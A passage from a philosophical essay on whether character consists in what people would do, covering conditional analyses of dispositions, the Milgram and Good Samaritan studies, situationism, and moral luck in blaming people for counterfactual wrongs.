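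The list of exceptions is also endless. For the brave man, they include drink, concussion, a broken ankle and the false belief that everyone is already out of the building. We could replace the list with "in normal conditions", but *Teleological Dispositions* argues, following Fara, that this phrase is likely to be empty. If the normal conditions for a poison are just those in which it would kill, we have learned only that it would kill whenever it would kill. A coward could say equally truly that he would have been brave if nothing had stopped him. Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis*, considered a range of possible defences against masks and mimics and concluded that some fail and the rest threaten to make Lewis's amendments redundant.

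### Counting cases

All these analyses depend on what would happen in one or a few situations close to the actual one. They can fail even without finks or masks. *Teleological Dispositions* adapts an example of a concrete block that will survive any blow from a sledgehammer except one in exactly the right spot with exactly the right force. By chance, anyone who struck it in the next two seconds would strike it in just that way. For those two seconds it is true that the block would shatter if struck, even though it is as sturdy as ever.

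People have weak spots too. Imagine a bookkeeper who would steal only to pay for her son's medical treatment. He is ill this week, and a large sum of cash is due at her office. In the situation most similar to her actual one in which she faces temptation, she takes the money. Yet she would have resisted almost any other temptation in almost any other week.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, count such accidents among five problems that conditional analyses face in addition to finks and masks. They propose that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances S if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of S-cases. An S-case is a situation in which S obtains, specified in every detail that is causally relevant to the response. For a glass, each case specifies the height of the fall, the hardness of the floor, any packing and any sorcerers. The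 glass is fragile because it would break in enough of these cases. Cases with packing or sorcerers don't have to be excluded, because there are too few of them to change the result. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which is difficult to do with only a statement that is either true or false of each glass.

Suppose two clerks, Clara and Edwin, work in the same office and have never stolen anything. We list 100 possible temptations. In 80 of them the clerk could take something small, such as stamps or a few pounds on an expenses claim, and in the other 20 a year's salary. Clara would steal in 4 of the small cases and 12 of the large ones. Edwin would steal in 24 of the small cases but only 1 of the large ones.

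| | Clara | Edwin |
|---|---|---|
| Would steal, out of 80 small cases | 4 | 24 |
| Would steal, out of 20 large cases | 12 | 1 |
| Honest, if every case counts once | 84% | 75% |
| Honest, if each large case counts four times | 67.5% | 82.5% |

If every case counts once, Clara is more honest than Edwin. If each large case counts four times, the cases have a total weight of 160. Those in which Clara would steal account for 52 of it and those in which Edwin would steal account for 28, so Edwin is more honest. The ranking changes once a large case counts for a little under two small ones. It changes because of how much each case matters to the person asking, even though the clerks and what they would do in each case stay the same.

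A third clerk who would steal in 30 of the small cases and 15 of the large ones is still less honest than Clara and Edwin, however we weight the cases. But when two people have different weaknesses, there may be no answer to who is more honest until somebody decides which circumstances count and how much. Using 100 cases is also a simplification. Real temptations vary continuously in the sum involved and the risk of discovery, so there are infinitely many of them. We can't find a proportion just by counting them, so we need some principle for weighting them. *Teleological Dispositions* cites the philosopher Troy Cross's complaint that once some cases weigh more than others, the proposal is hardly better than an appeal to normal conditions.

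The same paper offers a computer processor as a counterexample. The processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding tasks. But anyone able to build such a processor would know that it needed cooling, so in nearly all the relevant cases a fan is running and the processor stays cool. A man with a violent temper may be in a similar position. Because he knows about his temper, he never drinks, avoids his brother and leaves the room when voices rise. In most situations where somebody might provoke him, he has already taken precautions. He would hit someone in only a small proportion of cases, but he takes the precautions because he has the temper. One could reply that a man who manages his temper so well isn't violent, and for many purposes that is more useful to know. A full description of him would still mention both the temper and the precautions.

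The suitable proportion also varies with the disposition. Hájek suggests that we may call rattlesnakes disposed to attack when provoked even if they attack less than half the time, because other snakes are much more docile. A man is alarmingly disposed to violence if he would kill in even one quarrel out of fifty, but someone who would tell the truth only that often is a liar.

### Whether there is always a fact

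We have assumed that for each temptation there is a fact about whether Clara would steal. Dummett questioned such assumptions in his essay "Truth" (1959), using the example of Jones, who never met danger. Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* (2017) presents the example as a problem about whether a statement must be either true or false. If "Jones was brave" means that he would have acted bravely had he met danger, and nothing anyone could have observed in his life supports this or its opposite, must the statement still be true or false?

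A realist about bravery holds that someone either would have acted bravely or would not have, even if nobody can ever know which. Dummett thought that we cannot take this for granted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, his anti-realism rests on the idea that understanding a sentence means being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, which introduces a later paper of his, sets out the resulting argument. People show that they understand a statement by agreeing when the evidence supports it, disagreeing when the evidence is against it, and suspending judgement when there is none. This behaviour does not show that they grasp what it would be for the statement to be true if no evidence could ever show it.

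As a general principle, this has consequences that most people would reject. The guide gives the example of the two princes who died in the Tower of London, and supposes for simplicity that either Richard III or Henry, Earl of Richmond, had them killed. The surviving evidence doesn't show which of them did, but few of us would conclude that there is no fact about it. Similarly, Jones could have had a settled state of mind or brain that would have kept him steady in a fire, even if all trace of it has since disappeared. Dummett's example is more troubling if Jones never had such a state and nothing in him favoured one response over the other. It is then hard to see what could make it true that he would have been brave, however much we knew about him.

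Jones can still be either brave or not brave in that case. It is easy to confuse "it is false that Jones would have acted bravely" with "Jones would have acted in some other way". Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, hold that either "he would have" or "he would not have" must be true. Lewis and Hájek deny this. If they are right, and Jones might have acted either way, both counterfactuals are false. Jones was then not brave, because nothing made him reliable in danger, but he was not a coward either, which seems true of many people.

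The word "danger" is also part of the trouble, because it covers different situations. Perhaps Jones would have gone into a burning house but run from a bull. If so, there is no answer to what he would have done in danger until someone specifies the danger, just as there is no answer to whether a glass with one strong spot would break if struck until someone specifies the blow. The proportion account avoids this problem because it requires a response only in each fully described case.

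### Free choices

Another reason for doubt comes from theology. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and used this knowledge in deciding what to create. In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977), the philosopher Robert Adams objected that nothing could make such claims about free action true. In one of his examples, from the First Book of Samuel, David is in the town of Keilah and asks God whether Saul will come after him and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens.

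What could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed? The siege can't, since it never took place. It was not logically necessary that Saul would attack. David's staying could not have caused him to attack either, if a free choice is one that nothing beforehand determines, as Molina believed. Saul's character and intentions pointed towards a siege, but they do not guarantee it, because a person who is free in this sense can act out of character or change his mind. The argument that such counterfactuals have no ground in how things actually are is now called the grounding objection.

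Alvin Plantinga replied that it is more obvious that some of these counterfactuals are true than that every truth needs a ground of this sort. Even if he is right, his reply does little to help a dispositional account of character. That account counts what people would do as part of their character on the grounds that a difference in their responses comes from a difference in them. If nothing about Saul made it true that he would attack, we could learn nothing about what he was like from the fact that he would.

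Those who think that a choice can be free even if the person's beliefs, desires and character determine it can more easily explain what makes the counterfactual true, since Saul's state of mind could have settled what he would do. But we can believe in dispositions without resolving the dispute about free will. Hájek cites a remark by Jonathan Kvanvig, who is disposed to eat almost anything made of chocolate and thinks that this should not depend on whether his choices are free in Molina's sense. If they are, he might turn down the next piece, so it is not strictly true that he would eat it, but he is still disposed to.

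### What someone would probably do

Adams allowed that Saul's character and intentions could make it true that he would *probably* have besieged the city. He thought this was not enough for Molina, whose God has to know exactly what would happen. People choosing a treasurer or a hiding place have never had that kind of knowledge and can manage with probabilities. It is less clear, though, that we could blame someone for what they would probably have done.

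Even an ordinary object's disposition may make an outcome likely rather than certain. Hájek considers a glass that has a 90% chance of breaking if struck. The glass is clearly fragile, but it is false that it would break if struck, because it might not. Lewis's repair doesn't help. If the glass doesn't break, nothing has caused it to break, so it has no property that would be sure to do so. Hájek thinks most dispositions are like this.

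Adding "probably" to the simple analysis is not quite enough. Suppose a tenth of the glass's surface is so strong that a blow there would almost certainly do no harm, while a blow anywhere else would almost certainly break the glass. If struck, the glass would have a chance of breaking close to 0 or close to 1, depending on where the blow landed, rather than a 90% chance. The remedy is to give a chance for each fully described case and then combine these chances, as the proportion account combines plain facts about what would happen. Hájek warns that defining dispositions by such chances may be circular if the chances are themselves a kind of disposition. That is a problem for anyone who wants a definition, but the chances can still describe a person correctly.

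Suppose that in six cases out of ten the street is quiet when the family knocks, and there is a 95% chance that the householder would open the door. In the other four there are soldiers outside, and the chance falls to 50%. If all ten cases count equally, the overall chance is 77%. That figure would be reasonable for someone who wanted to know how far to rely on him in general. But the family can see whether there are soldiers in the street, so the two separate figures would be more useful to them.

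## Which circumstances count

The householder's overall figure of 77% would fall if more of the ten cases involved soldiers. Any account of character based on what people would do needs a way to choose its cases. Almost anyone would do something terrible in some possible circumstance, and most people would betray a friend under torture. If one such circumstance were enough, almost everyone would count as treacherous. Giving every possible circumstance equal weight doesn't help, because each of us would behave badly in infinitely many of them and well in infinitely many others.

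Even if every man has his price, as the proverb says, it does not follow that everyone has the same price, as Montmarquet (2003) points out in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*. An official who would take a bribe of ten pounds differs in character from one who would hold out for ten million. Bribes of money are easy to compare, but it is harder to say how many pounds equal a threat, a sleepless night or a flattering remark from the boss. We therefore still have to decide which circumstances matter and how much.

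### Ways of limiting the cases

It seems safe to leave out circumstances that would turn the person into somebody else. Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, counts only what people would do with their present character. On this view, it is no mark against a woman that she would have become a fanatic if she had grown up in Nazi Germany. However, Vranas does not leave out circumstances merely because they are extreme. A man who would betray his country under torture may have a good excuse, but a father who would inexcusably leave his children in a burning house is a worse man for it, even though such fires are rare. Discounting excusable behavior is sensible when judging how good someone is, but less useful when predicting what they will do. A prison guard who would hand over the keys to save his family would let prisoners escape, even though he has an excellent excuse.

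A more drastic limit is to count only normal circumstances. Most of our dealings with other people take place in them, and words like "generous" and "shy" mainly help us with those dealings. But ordinary life can keep people decent. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, recalls a man in Plato's *Republic* who lived well out of habit in an orderly city, then chose to be a tyrant when offered a new life after death. If only normal circumstances counted, he would have been as good as Socrates. Normal circumstances also differ between people. Burning buildings are normal for a firefighter but not for a librarian, so this limit leaves the librarian in the same position as the clerk who never met danger.

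We could instead count only circumstances that could easily have arisen. The philosopher Rik Peels gives such possibilities a role in blame. This standard excludes fantastic cases, but which circumstances could easily arise depends partly on luck. Suppose a teenager would join a gang if one tried to recruit him, and a gang moves into his street. His mother now has more reason to worry, but he has not become a worse person.

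The best circumstances for judging a trait seem to be those that call on it, such as danger for bravery and a chance to gain by deceit for honesty. *Character and Consistency* adds that some of them should be "diagnostic", meaning difficult enough that not everyone would behave well in them. Nearly everyone chats at a lively party, for example, so chatting there is poor evidence that someone is outgoing.

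People can still disagree about which circumstances call on a trait. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan complained that psychologists had treated pocketing stray change as a test of honesty, although what someone does with found objects is hardly central to honesty. He also thought a fair test must use situations that the person being tested sees as calling for the trait. Montmarquet rejects this requirement. Someone who passes a man slumped in a doorway and does not see that he needs help lacks something a compassionate person has.

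### Three famous studies

Even if we agree on which circumstances call for honesty, calling someone honest without qualification assumes that they behave in roughly similar ways across them. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this assumption by giving American schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about having cheated, fake their athletic results and steal small sums of money. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, says there were more than eight thousand children, aged between eight and sixteen. Children who cheated on one exam were likely to cheat on the next, but cheating on an exam was a poor predictor of stealing. The average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

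Later psychologists mostly accepted these figures but disputed what followed from them. Seymour Epstein argued that correlations look much higher when researchers compare averages over many occasions rather than single acts. The arithmetic supports him. If any two single tests correlate at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of *k* others at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If any two tests correlate at *r* = 0.23, the averages of two sets of ten tests would correlate at 0.75. But the average of ten tests would correlate with one further test at only about 0.42, and no number of tests could raise that above 0.48. A child's record can therefore be a good guide to how honest he will be overall but a much poorer guide to what he will do on any one occasion.

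In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, carried out in 1961 and 1962, an adult volunteer acting as "teacher" gave a memory test to a "learner", an actor in the next room. Each time the learner made a mistake, an experimenter told the teacher to give him a stronger electric shock, in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The shocks were fake. In the version Webber describes, the learner refused to continue at 150 volts, screamed at 270 and gave no response after 330. If the teacher objected, the experimenter had four set replies, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the basic version, 25 of the 40 teachers went to 450 volts, far more than psychiatrists had forecast.

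Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) analysed the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. In these, 323 of the 740 participants (43.6%) went to 450 volts.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Basic version, learner in the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
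| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row is the best evidence that few of the participants were sadists. Hardly anyone gave the strongest shock without orders to increase the voltage.

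Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full experiment, so Jerry Burger stopped his participants at 150 volts in a 2009 version. He found that 70% had been ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter in Milgram's experiment often went beyond his four set replies, and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. In 2020, Gina Perry and other researchers published an old analysis by Milgram's assistant, which found that in 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. The basic version therefore probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger because a scientist told them to. These problems cast less doubt on the differences between versions, although participants may have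 found some versions more believable than others.

In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson reported an experiment with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk, and some spoke about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they were late, 10% stopped to help, compared with 45% of those who thought they were on time and 63% of those who thought they were early. The students' religious and moral views made no reliable difference.

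The study had only 40 students, and the 10% was one man out of ten. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect of the parable, since 53% of those due to speak about it stopped, compared with 29% of the others. In a 1978 follow-up by Batson and other colleagues, being in a hurry had a much larger effect on participants who believed that the researchers badly needed their help. This suggests that some of the hurried seminarians felt torn between two people who were relying on them, rather than indifferent to the man in the doorway.

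Studies of bystanders have found equally large effects. Webber describes one in which 70% of participants who were alone offered help to a woman they heard crying out in the next room, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored her cries.

Unlike Hartshorne and May, the researchers in these studies of adults did not observe the same person in several situations. They measured how much a change of situation affects a whole group, and such an effect is compatible with lasting differences between its members. On Webber's interpretation, perhaps 10% of the seminarians would stop even when late, another 35% would stop unless they were late, a further 18% only with time to spare, and 37% not at all. Nobody tested any student in all three conditions, so we don't know that the seminarians can be ranked like this. But the results fit this interpretation as well as they fit the idea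 that the students had no lasting differences.

### Broad traits and narrow ones

Situationism is the view that behaviour depends more on the situation, and less on the person, than people typically assume. In 1999 the philosopher Gilbert Harman used it to argue that there is no evidence that people have character traits of the ordinary kind. Kupperman quotes him as saying that someone of seemingly ideal character will do "pretty much what anyone else will do in exactly that situation", apart from random variation. Harman allowed that people differ in their goals and in how they see a situation. Kupperman replies that a good person differs from others in just these respects, so Harman has conceded much of what he denied.

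John Doris is more moderate. He opposes what he calls globalism, the view that people show their traits reliably both when similar circumstances recur and across very different ones, and that good traits tend to go together. He accepts that people behave consistently when similar circumstances recur, and concludes that they have traits much narrower than honesty or courage. In one of Webber's examples, a man might have the courage to sail in rough weather with friends but not with new acquaintances.

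Doris's conclusion is compatible with the idea that character includes what people would do, since a narrow trait is still a disposition. But it casts doubt on many of our inferences about what they would do. If the club's treasurer has only honesty-with-small-sums-among-friends, the members can infer very little from his years of faithful service about what he would do with a large account.

Kupperman thinks Harman has attacked an unusually simple idea of character, on which an honest person must be honest everywhere. We call someone a good philosopher despite the occasional bad argument, and older ways of talking about character made similar allowances. Someone could be called honest about money but not about love affairs. Someone could also be called "capable of great cruelty", which meant that nobody should be surprised if he acted cruelly one day. For Kupperman, saying that a man is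 decent in familiar situations but unreliable in certain others describes his character. He thinks Milgram's results bear out Plato's view that most people are at best like this.

Kupperman also repeats a story he heard from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. When researchers ran the experiment at Princeton, one student walked out at the start, and he later exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. One second-hand story proves little, but if people have broad traits, we would expect to find such links between very different situations.

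Doris could accept Kupperman's description of the ordinary man, because a broad trait with enough exceptions is hard to tell apart from a collection of narrow ones. The difference depends on whether something connects the circumstances, so that behaviour in some of them helps predict behaviour in a new one.

Webber argues that a trait is a disposition to feel an inclination of a certain strength, rather than a disposition to act. On his view, a person may have several inclinations at once and acts on the strongest. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and stammered as they obeyed, which suggests that they were strongly inclined not to hurt the learner and even more strongly inclined to defer to the experimenter. If we knew the strength of each inclination, we could predict what someone would do in a situation that combined familiar features in a new way.

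This theory risks explaining anything, because after any act we can say that the strongest inclination won. Webber therefore wants psychologists to measure inclinations separately from the acts they produce. His example is a set of experiments by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen in which a man bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by an average of 79% in insulted students from the American South, compared with 42% in southerners who were not insulted. For northerners, the insult made no such difference. When a very large man then walked towards them, the insulted southerners stepped aside at about 3 feet and the other southerners at about 9. Nobody hit anyone, so a record of violent acts would not have shown these differences. The experiments show how researchers could detect an inclination that a person does not act on, but they compared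 groups and do not show that the same individual would be touchy in many different settings.

### Deplorable and heroic

Vranas makes the most unsettling argument from these experiments, starting from the fact that other experiments have brought out the best in people. In one from the early 1970s, students passed a technician who appeared to have just electrocuted himself. All but one helped, and about 71% of the helpers pulled him away from the equipment, many with their bare hands. In another, a woman on a beach asked a stranger to watch her things, and soon a man walked off with her radio. All 10 people she had asked chased the thief and stopped him. When she had asked only for a light, 4 of 36 people did.

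Vranas calls a person "fragmented" if they would act deplorably in an indefinitely long and varied list of situations and admirably in another such list. He argues that most people are fragmented, and that a fragmented person is neither good nor bad nor anything in between. Such a person would be like a lake with many hot and many cold areas, which has no overall temperature, not even a mild one.

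The experiments do not directly show that most people are fragmented. By Vranas's count, about 64% of Milgram's participants went at least halfway up the shock scale while confident that the shocks were real. In one large study, about 76% of those who had agreed to watch someone's belongings tried to stop the thief. Even if these figures hold for people in general, they guarantee only that at least 40% would do both, since everyone who would let the thief go might also be among those who would obey. Using a longer calculation, Vranas estimates that at least 71% of people are fragmented.

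The examples are open to question too. Chasing a man who has stolen a radio is admirable but not very heroic. *The Character of Character*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that Milgram's participants were too confused, pressured and distressed for their obedience to count as deplorable. Vranas also relies on the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Webber sets it aside because it had no control group and nobody had repeated it.

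A more basic difficulty is that Vranas's lists of situations ignore how often the situations arise. A woman who would behave terribly only in a wide variety of bizarre emergencies is fragmented, and so is a man who behaves terribly most weekends, provided that each would also behave admirably in enough other situations. If we weighted situations by how often they arise, we could easily tell these two apart. Vranas rejects views on which good behaviour can outweigh bad, because they allow a man who commits dreadful crimes in many situations to be good if he is admirable in enough others. That is a fair objection to giving character one overall score, but a weaker one to describing a person's good and bad tendencies separately. Vranas himself would replace overall verdicts with judgements about limited ranges of situations.

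In *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, Vranas (2009) adds that we can seldom tell which people are fragmented, so we are almost never justified in calling anyone good, bad or in between. We can still judge that a colleague is reliable with money if we have watched him handle it for years.

### Building the circumstances into the trait

Some psychologists responded to situationism by making the circumstances part of the description of the person. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright published the best-known study of this kind in 1994. Observers at a summer camp for children with behaviour problems recorded what 53 children did over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The records covered five kinds of situation: another child teased or provoked the child, another child approached in a friendly way, or an adult praised, warned or punished the child.

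For each situation, the researchers worked out how aggressive a child was compared with the other children in that situation, which gave each child an if-then profile. One boy might be unusually aggressive when an adult warned him but not when another child teased him, and another boy might show the reverse pattern, though both were equally aggressive on average. To test whether the profiles were just chance, the researchers divided each child's record into two sets of occasions and compared the profiles from each. For verbal aggression, the two profiles correlated at a little under 0.5 on average, with large differences between children. This is moderate stability, and it was found in an unusual group of children, using profiles with only five points each. It does suggest that some apparent inconsistency is part of a person's lasting character.

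Each "if" in a profile is narrow, as Doris would expect. But Mischel and Shoda later explained profiles by how people interpret situations and what they want from them. If a boy lashes out at warnings because he takes them as humiliation, he may also lash out when a referee penalises him or a teacher corrects his spelling. We could then predict what he would do in situations that never arose at camp.

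Whole Trait Theory, which treats the spread of a person's states over time as half of a trait, grew out of a 2001 study by Fleeson. He asked students to rate their own recent behaviour several times a day for about two weeks. The typical student acted very outgoing at some moments and very withdrawn at others, and covered nearly the whole range for other traits too. But each student's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another. In 2009, Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined 15 studies of this kind and found correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 between people's scores on ordinary personality questionnaires and their average behaviour.

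More recent tests support parts of both models. Ryne Sherman and colleagues (2015) had about 200 students report on their situations and behaviour eight times a day for a week. Personality and situation each helped to predict what the students did. If-then profiles would also lead us to expect people with different personalities to respond differently to the same situation, but the study found little sign of this. Niclas Kuper and colleagues (2022) looked at such differences directly and found them in daily life.

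Because people may flatter themselves when they report their own behaviour, Kathryn Bollich and colleagues (2016) recorded snatches of sound from participants' daily lives over two weekends. Some participants showed sympathy, gratitude and other everyday moral behaviour more often than others, and these differences were fairly stable from one weekend to the other. *Moral Character*, a chapter in a 2025 handbook edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins, reviews the wider research and describes moral dispositions as fairly consistent across situations and over time.

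These findings are strong evidence against Harman's claim that there are no ordinary traits. They are less useful for predicting how people would behave under a dictatorship or in a shipwreck, because two weeks of student life include hardly any situations like these.

### Typical circumstances and rare ones

A distribution of the kind Fleeson measures weights each situation by how often the person meets it, so nobody has to choose the weights. This suits a general description. Someone who asks what a new neighbour is like wants to know how the neighbour behaves on most days, and it is fair for the answer to reflect the company the neighbour keeps. Montmarquet points out that people's characters affect which situations they get into. He pays his bills on the first of each month, while a richer neighbour falls into debt by lavishing money on mistresses. Montmarquet might behave as badly if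 he had the same debts, but his habits are part of the reason he doesn't have them.

The same weighting is dangerous when one rare failure would be a disaster. Suppose a chemical plant must choose between two night supervisors, Asha and Ben, and has an emergency one night in a thousand. A mistake costs £100 on an ordinary night and £1 million in an emergency.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job properly on an ordinary night | 99% | 95% |
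| Does the job properly in an emergency | 50% | 98% |
| Does the job properly, over all nights | 98.95% | 95.0% |
| Expected cost of mistakes per night | about £501 | about £25 |

Asha is more dependable than Ben in the sense that matters to colleagues who work with her every week, but the plant should still hire Ben because he would do better in an emergency. An if-then profile would list what each of them would do in an emergency separately, but only if someone had been able to fill in that entry. After a year of ordinary nights, the manager would have hundreds of observations in Asha's favour and probably none from an emergency.

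## Blame and praise for what one would have done

The plant manager can turn Asha down because she would probably fail in an emergency, without blaming her for a failure that never happened. But some philosophers think people deserve as much blame for wrongs they would have committed as they would deserve for committing them.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) imagined a man who left Germany for business reasons in 1930 and led a quiet, harmless life in Argentina. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. We condemn the officers but not the emigrant, although he may have a clean record because his work took him abroad. This is an example of circumstantial moral luck, in which the situations people happen to face affect how much blame or praise they deserve. Nagel thought that our ordinary moral attitudes would be unrecognisable without it, but also that it can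 seem irrational on reflection.

The emigrant is an imperfect test case because Nagel says only that he *might* have become an officer, and years under the regime might have changed him, as the fire changed the ship's steward. Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of two judges, described in Hartman's *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, avoids this problem. Each judge would freely take a bribe if offered one, but only one gets an offer, and he takes it. Khoury notes in *Moral Luck* that the judges have the same character, while the two Germans arguably do not.

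### The case for equal blame

The argument for blaming the judges equally relies on a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states roughly as follows: we should not assess two people differently if the only differences between them are due to factors beyond their control. Both judges would accept a bribe, and neither controls whether anyone offers him one, so by this principle they are equally blameworthy. The principle is attractive because we already follow it in many cases. For example, if two drivers are equally careful and a dog runs in front of one of them, we do not blame that driver more.

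However, the principle would also be satisfied if neither judge deserved any blame. Hanna (2012) points out in *Moral Luck Defended* that this approach would leave nobody to blame for anything, because for anything a person does, we can imagine someone just like them whom luck prevented from doing it. To blame both judges equally instead, we need something about the second judge that makes him as bad as a bribe-taker, and the only plausible candidate is that he would have taken the bribe.

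Michael Zimmerman holds that people can be blameworthy because of what they would have done. In his main example, George shoots and kills his target, while Georg, who is just as determined to kill his own, cannot shoot because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility, meaning what someone is responsible for, from its degree. George is responsible for a death and Georg is not, but they are equally blameworthy. Georg is at least responsible for making plans. A judge who would have taken a bribe but made no plans to do so has nothing to be responsible for, yet Zimmerman considers him as blameworthy as a judge who took one. On this view, a person can be responsible without being responsible *for* anything.

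Zimmerman also counts what people would do if their characters were different. If Georg held back only because he was timid, Zimmerman considers him as blameworthy as George. This goes well beyond a dispositional account of character, because a man too timid to shoot anyone has no disposition to do it. So one can believe that character includes what people would do without accepting Zimmerman's view of blame.

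Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, also defend equal blame, but they try harder to explain why equal blame seems wrong. In their example, White is about to kill Orange when he finds that Green has already done it. They suggest that we blame Green more than White mainly because we can never be certain that White would have gone through with it. They also point out that we think worse of White than of someone who would have collaborated with the Nazis but never had the chance. White came closer to acting, so we have better evidence of what he would have done.

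This must be part of the explanation, but White also formed an intention to kill and began to carry it out, which is bad in itself. Enoch and Marmor mention this alternative and reply that we can construct cases without significant preparations or intentions. The second judge is such a case. If we knew for certain that he would take a bribe, many people would think much worse of him, but I doubt that most would think he deserved as much blame as a judge who had sold a verdict.

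Enoch and Marmor's other explanation is that whether someone deserves blame or praise is a separate question from whether it is a good idea for others to express it. Debbie risks her life to save a drowning child, and Edward would have done the same if he had been on the beach. They think the two are equally praiseworthy, but that we have reason to celebrate only Debbie, because her rescue sets an example for others. That is a good reason to give Debbie a medal, but it does not show that Edward deserves one.

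Hartman also describes the view of Rik Peels, who limits the relevant circumstances to those that could easily have arisen. Peels thinks something is a matter of luck only if it was beyond the person's control and could easily have gone differently. On this view, the second judge is blameworthy if he could easily have received an offer, but nobody is blameworthy for what they would do in a far-fetched catastrophe.

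### Jimmy, Jenny and Ben

Hanna tests these views with the case of Jimmy, who has promised his wife that he will stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids driving past then. If people deserve the same blame for what they would do as for doing it, Jimmy is as blameworthy as a man who breaks such a promise. That seems wrong, because he is keeping his promise and plans his driving so that he will.

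Blameworthiness would still depend on luck if what people would do in a situation counted against them only when they could not control whether they faced it, although one could propose this restriction to prevent that. Jimmy would escape blame because he can control whether he drives past the McDonald's while it is open. If it closed down, he would lose that control, but it would still be true that he would give in if he drove past it while it was open. The restaurant's closure would therefore make him as blameworthy as a promise-breaker.

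Another reply is to count more of what is true of Jimmy, including that he avoids temptation when he can. He might then deserve only the milder blame due to someone who breaks a promise on impulse. Hanna answers with a case about praise, in which a racist would help a suffering person of another race out of real sympathy if he met one. He hates this about himself and avoids such meetings. His sympathy is a good feature of his character, but it would be strange to praise him for help he takes care never to give.

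Hanna's other character, Jenny, lives in an isolated and peaceful utopia. She has never developed the traits that would lead her to resist a tyrant, and in conditions like those of Nazi Germany she would collaborate. Hanna denies that she is as blameworthy as someone who actually collaborated. He thinks people deserve blame when they fail to respond to good reasons. Jimmy may have a reason to work on his weakness, since he could end up outside the restaurant by accident, but Jenny has no strong reason to prepare for a tyranny she will never meet. Zimmerman could insist that she is as bad as the collaborators, but he would then be asking us to give up a firm judgement about a case for the sake of a general principle. That principle needs more support than its own plausibility.

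Peels can agree with Hanna about Jenny, because the situation in which she would be a tyrant is too remote. He can say the same about Sandra, one of Hartman's examples, a mild-mannered woman who would organise the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people in some very distant possible situation. Hartman's Ben is a harder case for him. Ben is neither very good nor very bad. His parents could easily have been on a plane that crashed because of faulty maintenance, and if they had been, he would have killed several of the airline's employees in revenge. Peels's view appears to make Ben as blameworthy as a murderer for what he would have done if his parents had been on that plane.

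Peels might say that grief would have turned Ben into a different sort of person. This reply works only if Ben is not vengeful now. If he is already vengeful in a way that bereavement would bring out, he has a serious flaw, and his friends might reasonably be alarmed to learn of it, but they would still have no reason to treat him as a man who had killed several people.

Hartman also objects to the amount of blame involved. There are infinitely many circumstances in which each of us would freely do something wrong. If each adds to the blame we deserve, we are all infinitely blameworthy, and by the same reasoning infinitely praiseworthy. Nothing we actually do could then make much difference to the total. Peels's limit may make the number finite, but possible misdeeds would still vastly outnumber actual ones. A single lie that made someone slightly less honest might make them blameworthy for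 thousands more possible lies.

Zimmerman could avoid infinite totals by averaging over the circumstances instead of adding them up. He would then need a way to weight them, which is as difficult here as it was in measuring honesty. Averaging also makes actual wrongdoing count for too little. Suppose a man would commit murder in only one of a million equally weighted circumstances, and that circumstance arises. If the actual case gets no extra weight, his murder makes up a millionth of his moral record. If it does get extra weight, his blame depends after all on luck in which circumstances he met.

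### A 99% chance of murder

The case for equal blame requires a fact about what each person would freely have done, and some philosophers deny that there are such facts. Zimmerman thinks his argument can use probabilities instead. He concludes that if there was a 99% chance that Georg would have killed his target without the truck in the way, Georg has either 99% of George's responsibility or a 99% chance of being equally responsible. Zimmerman leans towards the second.

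Hanna replies that these conclusions depend on different claims. Suppose a murderer deserves 100 units of blame. There is a 99% chance that Georg deserves all 100 only if it is *probably true that he would have fired*. But if there are no facts about what people would freely have done, it cannot be true that he would have fired, so the probability that he deserves the 100 units on that basis is zero.

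The other claim is that Georg *would probably have fired*, which could be true because of his mood, plans and reasons. On this basis, he might deserve 99 units. But Hanna points out that this doesn't follow from the principle about luck. Georg might not have fired even with a clear view, so the truck may not be the only difference between him and George.

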